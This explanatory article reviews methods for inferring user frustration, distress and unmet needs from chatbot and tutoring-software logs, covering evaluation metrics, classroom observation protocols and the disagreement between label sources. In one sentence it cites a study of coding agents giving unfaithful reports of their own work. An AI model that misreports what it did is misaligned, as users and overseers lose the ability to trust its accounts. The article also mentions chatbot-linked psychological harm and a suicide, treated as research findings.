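# Detecting user frustration and distress from chatbot conversation logs

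## What are frustration, distress and unmet need, and what can a conversation log show of them?

Detecting user frustration and distress from conversation logs means inferring a person's state from the stored record of a chatbot session. This record, called the interaction log, contains the messages and any other data the software saved, such as timings, clicks, retries, ratings and the point where the person left. Researchers on tutoring software have for more than a decade inferred boredom or frustration from students' answers, response times and requests for hints. D'Mello and Jensen call this "sensor-free" detection in *Emotional Learning Analytics* because it needs no camera, microphone or body sensor. Providers of AI assistants now attempt something similar with ordinary conversations, often by having a language model read them. They look for annoyance with the software, needs that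 the assistant fails to meet, and users who are in crisis.

### Three states that come apart

Frustration arises when an obstacle keeps a person from a goal. This definition follows the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, cited in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024), a study of an automated system that books appointments and routes callers. When someone uses an assistant, the goal is usually something they want from that session. Suppose a user asks for the total of a column of invoices, gets a wrong figure three times and types "STILL wrong, can you not add?" If the fourth figure is right, she was frustrated but still got the total she wanted.

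Users can meet an obstacle without becoming frustrated. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found friction, meaning any event that impedes or slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations with the assistant Claude. This friction often led to clarification or learning. A detector that treated every obstacle as frustration would flag about half of these conversations.

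An unmet need is a goal or need that the conversation did not serve, whether or not the user complained. Suppose a man asks how to appeal a parking fine and gets the procedure for a different city. He notices the mistake, decides the appeal isn't worth the trouble, types "ok, thanks" and closes the window. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations labeled as failures, the user, like the man with the parking fine, gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure labels came from the model, not from the users.

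Distress is suffering or crisis in the person's life, and it may have nothing to do with the assistant. For example, a user might write that her family would be better off without her, then thank the assistant for being the one who listens and give it a thumbs-up. A scale for counselling transcripts in *Beyond Reflection* (2026) runs from 0, no distress, through everyday worry and suffering that disrupts daily life, to 3, which covers crisis, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the severe end. Its 718 test conversations, with user messages written by clinicians, cover 23 kinds of suicide and self-harm presentation and are labelled by whether the distress is explicit or only implied.

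That last combination does occur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. One had declared love for the chatbot and died by suicide while exchanging messages with it. The study included only cases of reported harm, so it cannot show how common such cases are, but it does show that warmth towards an assistant is not evidence that a user is safe. A user can also be distressed while their need is met, as when someone grieving asks for help with a eulogy and gets a good one.

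Disengagement, the withdrawal of effort from a task, is also distinct from frustration. It includes guessing, abusing hints, drifting off and leaving, and frustrated people may do none of these. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies users who challenged a programming agent's account of its own work. About 40% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, but some of these users kept rerunning the build and reporting exactly what still failed.

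Companies have long used sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of a text as positive, neutral or negative, to summarise conversations. Of the invented cases above, it would probably rate the invoice conversation as the most negative, although the user got her total. The parking-fine conversation would look neutral or mildly pleasant. The late-night conversation mixes despair with gratitude, so its score would depend on which was weighted more heavily. Even a negative score would not distinguish a person in danger from one annoyed about arithmetic.

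Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, measured part of this gap in 70,450 customer-support conversations. One language-model prompt labelled the customer's tone, and another estimated the customer's satisfaction. The two results disagreed in 44% of conversations, but this does not show which was right. Potteiger works for the company whose platform produced both. Customers' own ratings, available for 3,911 conversations, are better evidence. They correlated only moderately with the satisfaction estimate (0.47) and less with tone (0.36).

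### What the log holds and what it lacks

Much of the usable evidence in a conversation log lies in what users do with their words. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI products using conversation logs, lists the signs its detector looks for: users correct the assistant, rephrase after a misunderstanding, ask for an explanation, repeat a request, voice disappointment or give up early. The detector gives a correction full weight, a repetition 0.8, and negative sentiment and abandonment only 0.5 each. These weights are design choices, but it is reasonable to trust tone less than corrections or repetition.

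A message's place in the conversation matters as much as its wording. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which a user asks for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then sends one word, "SHORTER". The user had marked the assistant's draft as dissatisfying, but the word alone shows little of that dissatisfaction. The capitals show none of it, because the user had typed the original request in capitals too.

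Ratings are a limited guide to how a conversation went, because few people leave them and they can mislead. Customers rated 5.55% of the conversations in Potteiger's data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users gave these a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

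A user's departure is just as ambiguous. Users may leave because the answer gave them what they needed, because it was useless, or for a reason unrelated to the chat. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues rejected hang-ups as a label for frustration for this reason and noted that frustrated callers sometimes stay on the line. Shao and colleagues could count users who restarted within a chat, but not those who left it.

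A text log does not record the user's face or voice. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) compares judgments of automated check-in calls to patients made from recordings and from transcripts. A model given the recording is instructed to attend to tone, pacing, pauses and pitch, while a model given the transcript has only the wording. Keeping the audio would not by itself recover the missing information. In the tests in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), none of eight speech models reported frustration in a mildly frustrated synthetic voice unless the words were frustrated too.

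A conversation log also leaves out most of the user's life outside the session. Sharma and colleagues' privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they mostly could not tell whether people acted on what the assistant told them. A log may also not show whether a despairing user has a therapist, a friend nearby, or no one.

### From feeling to flag

Several steps separate a feeling from a detector's output, and each step loses information. D'Mello and Jensen stress that nobody can measure an affective state directly, and that the same emotion appears differently in different situations.

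A conversation log can show a feeling only if the person expresses it, and many do not. In an example from Potteiger, a customer who was charged twice for a donation stayed courteous throughout, then gave the lowest possible rating and commented, "A definite run around."

The software must then record the expression. It saves the message the user sends, but usually not a sigh or an angrier draft the user deleted.

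Next, the record needs a ground-truth label, the interpretation that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a detector. The label may come from the user's own report, an outside reader, or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade conversations. Outside readers do not always agree. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinical reviewers who sorted health conversations by whether the main need was psychiatric were told that "reasonable people will disagree on some of these".

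Finally, the detector's operators choose the score at which it raises a flag. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted a description such as suicidal thinking. They set the threshold at 7 for most descriptions but at 9 for those concerning harm, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false flags.

Accuracy measures only how well a detector's flags match its labels. Even a detector that matched them perfectly would lack any information about the user's state that was lost before the labels were assigned.

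### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose that labellers have read 100 conversations and judged 20 of them frustrated. A detector then goes through the same 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled frustrated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Labelled not frustrated | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of conversations in which the state occurs, is 20%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 12 of 24, or 50%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the detector, and it falls when the same detector is used to find a rarer state.

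The detector is correct on 80 conversations, but a program that never flagged anything would also be correct on 80. Similarly, the satisfaction estimate in Potteiger's data agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation had gone well, but about 91% of the ratings were favourable. Predicting a favourable rating every time would have done about as well. The estimate found only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated low.

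Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. In the table, label and flag match in 80% of conversations. Two labellers who marked 20% and 24% of the conversations at random would match in 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76, or about 66%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.42. The program that never flags gets 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare human labellers. The three experts who labelled 555 dialogues for Hernandez Caralt and colleagues reached 0.48, and the clinicians in *DistressBench*, who judged chatbot replies against written criteria, reached 0.64. Kappa also changes with the base rate, so Rein and colleagues report a second coefficient beside it.

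Another common summary, macro-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated separately for frustrated and other conversations and then averaged so that both groups count equally, whatever their size. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had deployed a keyword filter that searched for insults and profanity. Every conversation it flagged was frustrated, but it caught only 1% of the frustrated conversations, so its macro-F1 was just 0.41.

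All these figures assume a fixed threshold. To judge a detector across all thresholds, researchers plot precision against recall at each one and measure the area under the curve. The chance level of this area is the base rate. A detector that scores conversations at random flags a random sample at any threshold, and a random sample contains true cases at the base rate. Its precision therefore stays at the base rate as recall runs from 0 to 1.

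In Saito and colleagues' English data, 17.8% of user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The best detectors reached an area under the precision-recall curve of about 33%, which is nearly twice the 17.8% expected by chance but still far from reliable. The same score would be a smaller improvement over chance in their Japanese data, where 26.1% of messages followed such a reply.

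### Three uses, three standards

How accurate a detector must be depends on how its operator uses the flags. Individual flags can be least reliable when the operator only wants to measure how common a state is across a whole population, because analysts can correct for errors of known size. The detector in the table flags 24% of conversations when the true share is 20%. With *f* for the flagged share, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity, the true share is (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1), here 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%. The correction holds only if recall and specificity are the same in the new conversations, and for a rare state a small mistake about specificity can shift the estimate by more than the true share. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 of 1.5 million conversations, and caution against treating such rates as high-precision estimates.

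Precision matters more when the goal is to improve a product, because people read the flagged conversations to find problems to fix. In Potteiger's data, the satisfaction estimate and the tone label flagged almost the same share of low-rated conversations, but 51% of the estimate's flags were correct, compared with 29% of the tone label's. Low recall is acceptable if the missed cases resemble the flagged ones, but often they will not. Visible failures in Potts and Sudhof's data were especially associated with software development, where users can spot mistakes and tend to point them out, so a team that relied on complaints would fix programmers' problems first.

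Acting on one person is the most demanding use, because errors can't average out as they might across a group. If an assistant relied on the detector in the table, it would respond to 24 users, half of them not frustrated, and miss 8 who were. That may be tolerable when the response is an offer to try another approach. It would be a poor basis for escalation, which means passing a conversation, or notice of it, to a human. If the figures were the same for suicidal crisis, 12 people who were not in crisis would have a stranger alerted to their private messages, and 8 people in danger would get no help.

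## How do tutoring systems infer frustration and disengagement from logs?

Tutoring programs log each answer and hint request with a timestamp. To build a detector from these logs, researchers usually send trained observers into classrooms to note what students seem to feel, then train a model to predict the observers' notes from the logs. *Sensor-free Affect Detection in Learning Environments* (Morais, Goldoni and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of log-based detectors. Twelve of the studies took their labels from human observers, and five used students' self-reports.

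### What the observers do

The observers in those studies followed BROMP, the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol. An observer stands in the classroom with a phone app and watches one student at a time, in an order set in advance. The observer has up to 20 seconds to record the first behaviour and the first emotional state the student shows. The usual behaviour codes are on task, on-task conversation, off task and gaming the system, which means advancing through the software without learning the material. The usual emotion codes are boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration. Observers record behaviour and emotion separately because a student can game the system while bored or frustrated.

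Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, in *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* (2015), define frustration as visible distress or annoyance. They warn that facial expressions alone can mislead, since concentrating students often scowl and frustrated students often smile. Observers therefore also consider posture, remarks, the student's screen and what has just happened in the room. In the developers' experience, observers agree substantially less when they concentrate on specific cues instead.

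To become certified, a trainee codes the same students at the same moments as a certified observer, ideally at least 60 times. Their agreement must reach a kappa of 0.6 for behaviour and for emotion, and many trainees need several attempts. Ocumpaugh and colleagues concede that any such cut-off is arbitrary and that the student might have named a different feeling from the one coded.

An observer who can't decide, or who sees something outside the coding scheme, enters a question mark. One example in the manual is a student who is still answering questions but crying so hard that she gasps for breath. If the scheme has no code for sadness, the observer should probably enter a question mark, and developers usually exclude those entries from training data. The standard method thus discards the cases closest to distress, so a detector's success with frustration is not evidence that logs can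 reveal a student in crisis.

### From log lines to a score

Developers next match each code to what the student was doing at that moment. In *Sensor-Free Affect Detection for a Simulation-Based Science Inquiry Learning Environment* (2014), Paquette, Baker and colleagues described doing this for Inq-ITS, a program in which middle-school students run simulated experiments. They synchronised the observers' handheld computers and the tutor's server to the same internet clock, then matched each code to the student's actions in the 20 seconds before it.

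Suppose that an algebra tutor asks a student to solve 3*x* + 7 = 25 and saves these lines:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | Problem opens |
| 10:14:40 | Answer 18, wrong |
| 10:14:46 | Answer 32, wrong |
| 10:14:49 | Answer 8, wrong |
| 10:14:52 | First hint requested |
| 10:14:55 | Second hint requested |

In an invented log, an observer enters "frustration" at 10:15:20. The student did nothing in the preceding 20 seconds, so a detector limited to that window would register only a pause. For this reason, Paquette, Baker and colleagues also calculated features (numbers that summarise a stretch of log) over the previous 60 seconds and over the student's last five actions. In this example, the last 60 seconds contain three wrong answers in a row, two hint requests and 25 seconds of idleness. The last five actions came 3.75 seconds apart on average. Morais and colleagues found that frustration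 detectors used much the same evidence: hint requests, runs of errors and their speed, and time spent inactive.

A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that links the features to the observers' codes. Logistic regression, one common choice, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. With invented weights, the total for this student might be

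*z* = −4 + 0.6 × 3 wrong answers + 0.5 × 2 hints + 0.04 × 25 idle seconds = −0.2

The score is 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), or about 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the student as frustrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss her.

The score does not mean she has a 45% chance of being frustrated, because developers often copy the rare frustrated moments in the training data until the two classes are closer in size, which pushes all the scores up. They leave the test data in its natural proportions. They also usually train a separate detector to distinguish each state from all the others, try several algorithms and keep the best. Decision trees, another common choice, replace the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student has made more than two errors in a row.

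Finally, developers test the detector on students whose data it has not used. They might split the students into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has served as the test. Each student's data must stay in one group. Otherwise the detector could score well by learning that one student goes quiet when annoyed, which would not help it with other students. This procedure tests the detector on new students from the same kind of class, but gives little evidence of how well it would work in a different population.

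### How far above chance did frustration detection come?

Besides kappa, these studies report A′, which is equivalent to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment of frustration than to a randomly chosen moment without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 whatever the base rate, and perfect ranking gives 1.

In 2012, Baker and colleagues used BROMP labels to build the first cross-validated detectors of emotional states for Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a mathematics program. They had fewer than 1,000 labels and chose from 232 features. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors that Pardos and colleagues built in 2014 for ASSISTments, another mathematics tutor. In *Sensor-Free or Sensor-Full* (2015), Paquette, Mott and colleagues tested detectors on US Military Academy cadets playing vMedic, a game that trains combat medics.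 In *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*, Harrison, Wixon and colleagues used eighth-graders' own ratings of their frustration in MathSpring, a mathematics tutor, instead of observers' codes.

| Tutor | Students | What the figures cover | Kappa | A′ or AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra, 2012 | under 100 | average over states | 0.30 | – |
| ASSISTments, 2014 | 229 | range over four states | – | 0.63 to 0.68 |
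| Inq-ITS, 2014 | 205 | frustration, three detectors | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
| vMedic, 2015 | 119 | frustration | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| MathSpring, 2016–17 data | 85 | frustration, two cut-offs | −0.17 and −0.04 | 0.39 and 0.53 |

Using observers' labels, a detector could rank a moment of frustration above another moment about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. It agreed with the observers much less than they agreed with each other; pairs of observers in the Inq-ITS study had kappas between 0.60 and 0.72. The MathSpring models did no better than guessing, but they used only four features and 129 reports of frustration, so they are weak evidence about how well detectors based on students' own ratings would work with more data.

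The Inq-ITS results look the best, but they may be inflated. Paquette, Baker and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three stages of an experiment, and trained each on only 10 to 13 moments of frustration. They also selected features using the same cross-validated scores they used to evaluate the detectors, so some features may have been selected by chance. The vMedic researchers guarded against this by repeating feature selection within each round of training, and their frustration detector had a kappa of 0.105. The two programs and their students also differed, so the stricter test may not explain the whole difference in results.

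The figures also exclude many moments that a working detector would have to handle. The researchers kept only 1,214 of the 4,155 observations from the Inq-ITS classrooms. They dropped 1,146 observations marked with a question mark, 331 of students who had been inactive for more than five minutes, and 1,464 made while students were doing something other than an experiment. Teachers might especially want to know about the inactive students.

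Some of the scores are weak because frustration is rare. Observers recorded it in 38 of the 1,214 Inq-ITS observations and 32 of the 755 in vMedic, which gives an algorithm few examples to learn from. Rarity also lowers kappa even when the detector is no worse. For example, a detector with 65% recall and 65% specificity has a kappa of 0.30 if students are frustrated in half of 1,000 observations. If they are frustrated in only 40, the detector catches 26 of those and wrongly flags 336 others. Its kappa falls to 0.06, and only 7% of its flags are right. This is how the vMedic detector could have a respectable A′ and a very low kappa.

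But the detectors for rare states did not always perform worst. Confusion made up 23% of the vMedic observations, yet its detector barely beat chance, with an A′ of 0.552. Boredom made up under 10%, and its detector reached 0.848. Bored cadets tended to stop doing anything in the game, and a detector that used only this inactivity achieved a kappa of 0.362, higher than the full detector for any other state. Paquette, Mott and colleagues suggest that confusion may not have affected cadets' actions consistently. A log-based detector depends on a feeling changing people's actions in similar ways, as boredom did in vMedic.

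Botelho, Baker and Heffernan (2017), in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning*, applied more powerful algorithms, recurrent neural networks, to ASSISTments logs. These networks read actions in sequence and carry information forward, so a wrong answer can count differently after two hints than after none. The study covered 646 students, with 204 features and more than 7,000 labels. Harrison and colleagues note that kappa and AUC gave conflicting results in this study, as they did in MathSpring. That can happen because kappa, unlike AUC, depends on the chosen threshold.

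In the review by Morais and colleagues, neural networks and decision trees generally gave the best results. The reviewers caution that the studies are hard to compare directly, because the programs, features and labelling methods all differed.

### Gaming and wheel-spinning

Some of the most useful detectors identify behavior rather than feelings. Work on gaming the system began after researchers noticed that students using a mathematics tutor weren't learning as much as expected. Classroom visits showed that many were trying to succeed by "exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material", in the definition that D’Mello and Jensen quote. A student might click through every hint until the last one gives the answer, or try numbers in quick succession until one works.

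Gaming and off-task behaviour are easier to detect than emotion because they are themselves patterns of actions in the log. In the ASSISTments study, detectors for these behaviours reached an A′ of 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 for emotional states. By the time of the BROMP manual, both ASSISTments and Cognitive Tutor contained hidden detectors that responded when a student's actions suggested gaming or off-task behaviour.

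A gaming detector still involves interpretation. The invented algebra log, with three quick wrong answers and two hint requests three seconds apart, could come from a student who is guessing, one who is upset, or one who reads fast and wants to see how the solution works. What counts as gaming also depends on the software. In Physics Playground, a game in which students draw simple machines to move a ball, it includes piling up objects to reach the target without building the machine the designers intended.

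A long gap in the log may show that a student has gone off task, but it can't show whether she is chatting or reading a magazine. BROMP's developers left such distinctions out of the codes they used to train detectors because no program could learn them from a log. Going off task also isn't always harmful. Ocumpaugh and colleagues cite research in which it often helped students re-engage.

Wheel-spinning means making many attempts at a skill without mastering it. A developer can define it entirely from the log, so unlike gaming, it doesn't need a classroom observer. For example, the developer might count three correct answers in a row as mastery and flag any student who has tried ten problems on the same skill without reaching it. Who gets flagged depends on those two numbers, but anyone can check whether a student meets the rule. More practice of the same kind isn't helping a flagged student,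 but she may be cheerfully using the wrong method rather than frustrated.

### Conversation as evidence

Most of these tutors record clicks and short answers, but AutoTutor, which teaches subjects such as Newtonian physics and computer literacy, converses with students in ordinary language, so it is the closest predecessor of systems that look for frustration in chatbot logs. Paquette, Baker and colleagues explain that detectors for problem-solving tutors focus on timing, pauses and errors, while those for dialogue tutors tend to use what students say and how it changes over time.

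A tutoring system might ask why a parcel dropped from a moving plane lands ahead of the point where it was released. One student first writes "gravity", then "gravity pulls it down and it still moves forward", which is closer to the answer. Another writes "gravity makes it fall", then "gravity", then "idk". The two students started with similar answers and neither used an emotional word, but the second student's replies got shorter and came no closer to an explanation. A detector can use that change because the system has an expected answer to compare each reply with.

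D'Mello and Jensen describe a later version, Affective AutoTutor, that combined interaction patterns with body movements and facial features to detect boredom, confusion and frustration. Its performance therefore can't show how well these emotions can be detected from conversation alone. The 2024 review by Morais and colleagues can't show this either, because they excluded studies that inferred emotion only from text.

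### Logs compared with cameras

In one laboratory comparison using an automated tutor, detectors based on facial features outperformed those based on posture or interaction logs. Kai, Paquette and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Video-based and Interaction-based Affect Detectors in Physics Playground* (2015) that the study relied on hand-annotated facial features, which would be impractical in a school.

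Kai and colleagues compared log-based and video-based detectors in a school, where 137 students played Physics Playground in front of inexpensive webcams. They trained both kinds of detector on the same BROMP codes. The log-based detector for frustration used how many times students restarted levels, how many levels they tried and completed, and how many trophies they won in less than the average time. The video-based detectors used facial expressions and movement that software identified in the webcam footage.

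D'Mello and Jensen report that the face detectors were more accurate than the log detectors, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the emotional state. However, the face detectors worked in only 65% of cases, because students moved too much, covered their faces or sat in poor light. The log detectors worked in almost all cases. Combining the two extended coverage to 98%, with accuracy within 5% of the face detectors'. Some of the face detectors' advantage may come from the labels, since BROMP observers look at students' faces when choosing a code.

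In the vMedic study, posture was a much worse guide to frustration than logs. A depth camera tracked the position of each cadet's head and shoulders, and the researchers used this data to compute 73 features, such as leaning back or shifting about. The posture detector for frustration had an A′ of 0.518, close to guessing, while the log detector reached 0.692. Logs also did better for every other state tested.

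Posture may still be useful evidence despite that result, because earlier laboratory studies had found links between posture and emotion. In vMedic, up to ten cadets took part at a time, and the camera sometimes mistakenly tracked an observer walking behind a cadet. The observers also found the cadets less expressive than the students they usually watched, perhaps because of military norms. Any camera system would probably have similar problems outside a laboratory, which helps explain why researchers kept working on logs even where facial data gave better scores.

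### Larger samples and actual use

The early detectors were built from small samples, so their results may be unstable. In a 2019 study, Jensen and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 1,500 students did not give stable results. Most of the studies in the review by Morais and colleagues, which covers the Jensen study, had fewer than 350 students.

The largest dataset came from Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform. In 2019, Hutt and colleagues used 133,966 self-reports from 69,174 students to predict 18 states from general actions such as pausing a video or taking a quiz. D'Mello and Jensen report that the correlation between predicted and reported states averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how students ranked. The larger sample made the estimates more dependable, but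 general activity was still an imprecise guide to what any one student felt.

Researchers have mainly used emotion detectors to study groups. *Boredom Across Activities, and Across the Year* uses boredom detectors to track how boredom changed over the 2012–13 school year among 70,000 students using the Reasoning Mind mathematics program. Pardos and colleagues ran their ASSISTments detectors on older logs from 1,393 students and found correlations with standardised test scores of 0.09 to 0.45 in absolute value. A later study found that the detected states also helped predict which students would enrol in college. These findings show that the detectors' scores carry information about students, but they are weaker evidence that the detectors recognise feelings. The detectors count errors and hint requests, which would be related to test results even if they had nothing to do with emotion.

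Few developers have used such a detector to respond to students while they work. Of the 19 studies that Morais and colleagues reviewed, only one described using its emotion detectors live. In that study, published by DeFalco and colleagues in 2018, the software showed a motivational message when it inferred that a student was frustrated. The review's search ended in December 2021, so all 19 studies predate ChatGPT.

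## Who can say what a user felt?

Developers trained most tutoring detectors on labels from classroom observers. Nobody observes people using a chatbot at home, so training or testing a detector on chat logs requires another source of ground-truth labels. The available sources often disagree, so a detector that matches one well may match another poorly.

### One message, six sources

Suppose that a woman asks an assistant to put twelve references in alphabetical order. The assistant returns eleven. She points this out, and the new list has all twelve, but two are in the wrong place. She types "never mind, I'll do it myself" and closes the window. Six sources might label her message like this:

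| Source | What the label records | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A feeling she notices and is willing to report | "A bit annoyed, mostly in a hurry" |
| Trained observer | Visible behaviour and its setting | Frustration if she sighs, otherwise concentration |
| Reader of the transcript | The feeling her words suggest to someone else | Frustration |
| Clinician | Signs of illness or danger | No concern |
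| LLM judge | The category that best fits the text and the instructions | Frustration |
| Behavioural proxy | An action in the log | No thumbs-down, but she left without a correct list |

The user has the most direct access to the feeling, but her report can still be inaccurate. *Says Who?* (Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024), which compared students' reports with observers' codes, cites evidence that people answer in ways that flatter them, rush through questions and sometimes fail to recognise their own state. Being asked can also change how they feel. A survey that popped up as this woman was leaving might annoy her more than the misplaced references had.

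Self-reports also take a lot of time to collect. For the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 recruits chatted with an assistant about set tasks, such as planning a trip, and rated 8,060 replies, about 70 each. Only 16% of the ratings were neutral or dissatisfied, so most of that effort produced examples of satisfied users.

A trained observer's judgment doesn't depend on the user's honesty or self-knowledge. However, people learn to hide their feelings as they get older. Few would let an observer sit beside them while they chat, so observation is practical mainly in classrooms and laboratories. Each observer can also watch only one person at a time.

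Reading transcripts is much cheaper. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paid online workers $2 to label five to ten social media posts. But readers have to guess how a stranger usually writes, and they bring their own expectations. For *UXBench* (2026), people with more than three years' experience in Chinese call centres judged, without practice examples, whether an assistant's reply would satisfy the user. Their judgements may partly reflect what satisfies helpline callers.

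Clinicians look for illness and danger, and annoyance over a reference list is neither. But "never mind, I'll do it myself" could worry them if the woman had been trying to find a therapist, because it might mean that she had given up on getting help. Clinicians are also expensive. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, paid doctors $65 a session to rate a median of 16 exchanges, or about $4 an exchange.

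An LLM judge can label far more conversations than people can, but its labels depend on its instructions, and it may give a definite answer where people would not. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two models judged which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. People answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while one model gave that answer for 7.4% of the pairs and the other for 0.6%.

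Behavioural proxies are easy to collect because the log already contains them, but each action can have several causes. In *UXBench*, a language model sorted the reasons for users' negative feedback into ten kinds of failure, including long-winded answers, unfinished tasks and misread requests. A thumbs-down on the reference list would show that the woman disliked it, but not whether she was upset. A customer who asks for a human may be fed up with the bot, or may need a refund that only an employee can approve.

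### Students' reports against observers' codes

Researchers rarely collect both observers' labels and self-reports from the same people. Zambrano and colleagues collected both from 124 middle-school students who played Crystal Island, a game about tracing the cause of an outbreak at a remote research station. The students played for about an hour a day over two days of science lessons. Two certified observers recorded 1,716 BROMP codes. A character in the game also texted the students on a virtual phone to ask how they felt, and they chose from focused, happy, bored, confused, frustrated and nervous. The students gave 547 reports, all but 27 of them prompted by milestones in the game.

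Observers and students described the same lessons very differently. Observers coded engaged concentration more than 80% of the time and boredom about 5%. Students called themselves focused in 28.9% of their reports and bored in 31.7%. Some of this gap may come from timing, because students reported mostly at milestones while observers worked through the class in a fixed order.

The researchers then trained one set of detectors on the self-reports and another on the observers' codes, using the same 98 candidate features. The two sets performed about equally well against their own labels, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.79 for the self-report detectors and 0.67 to 0.80 for the observer-based ones. These similar scores don't establish that the two sets were detecting the same states.

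However, when both sets scored the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds, their scores were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.24 for happiness, 0.20 for focus, 0.16 for frustration, 0.09 for boredom and 0.01 for confusion. Self-report scores for boredom correlated more strongly with observer-based scores for confusion (0.17) than with observer-based scores for boredom.

The detectors also relied on different evidence. Zambrano and colleagues sorted the features into nine types and compared their use across five states. In 25 of these 45 comparisons, the self-report detector shared no type of feature with the observer-based ones. The self-report detectors more often used a student's taste in video games, taken from a survey at the start of play. Because that taste doesn't change from minute to minute, the researchers suggest that students' reports partly reflect lasting attitudes, such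 as how much they like the game or the subject. Observers judge only what they see at the time, so if a student with no interest in microbiology got stuck and frowned, the observer might code confusion while the student reported boredom.

The lack of overlap may exaggerate the difference, though, because an algorithm can pick different features by chance when many features carry similar information and there are few examples to learn from.

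The two boredom detectors also correlated with different outcomes. Students with higher scores from the self-report detector had less confidence in their ability (−0.29) and less interest in the activity (−0.31). Those with higher scores from the observer-based detector also had less interest (−0.27), and they learned less (−0.39). The self-report detector's correlation with learning was also negative (−0.23) but not statistically significant, so the two detectors differ less on learning than the significance results alone suggest. Neither frustration detector correlated significantly with any of these measures.

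One source may be wrong. Students may tap the first option to get back to the game, or hide how they feel. Observers may mistake a quiet, bored student for a concentrating one, as Zambrano and colleagues accept. When they adjusted the observers' data so that each state was as common as in the students' reports, the observer-based boredom detector did better than the self-report one, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.67. This suggests that observers labelled boredom more consistently than students did, but they could have been consistently labelling something other than boredom.

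Zambrano and colleagues prefer another reading, that each source captures a different part of the student's state. The student knows about motives and past experience that an observer can't see, while the observer may notice a reaction the student hasn't yet reflected on. The researchers point out that both boredom detectors were related to outcomes that matter, which would be unlikely if either set of labels were mostly noise. Students with more clips in which both detectors indicated confusion learned less (−0.40), although this result comes from only 20 students. When the self-report detector indicated confusion but the observer-based one indicated concentration, the link with learning disappeared, and students with more of these clips tended to be more interested in the activity (0.18).

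The two readings are compatible, since some students can answer carelessly while others report something real that an observer can't see. The evidence on boredom suggests that each source captures something different. The evidence is inconclusive for frustration, because neither detector predicted anything else the researchers measured.

### How well do readers judge a writer's feelings?

With chat logs, someone who reads the transcript afterwards usually takes the place of an observer. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, tested how well this works in customer service. They had 179 people play customers in 2,148 written chats with an agent they believed was automated. Student workers wrote the agent's replies and steered each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending. For their first chat, participants later labelled their own messages with emotions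 such as anger, annoyance and gratitude.

The participants' labels differed notably from those of trained readers. The two sets agreed most on neutral messages, gratitude and anger, and less on annoyance and disappointment, which are closer to the everyday frustration an assistant causes. Faulty memory may explain some of the mismatch, because participants labelled the first chat only after finishing all twelve, which took about an hour and a half. They were also acting out invented problems, which may have made their feelings milder or harder to name.

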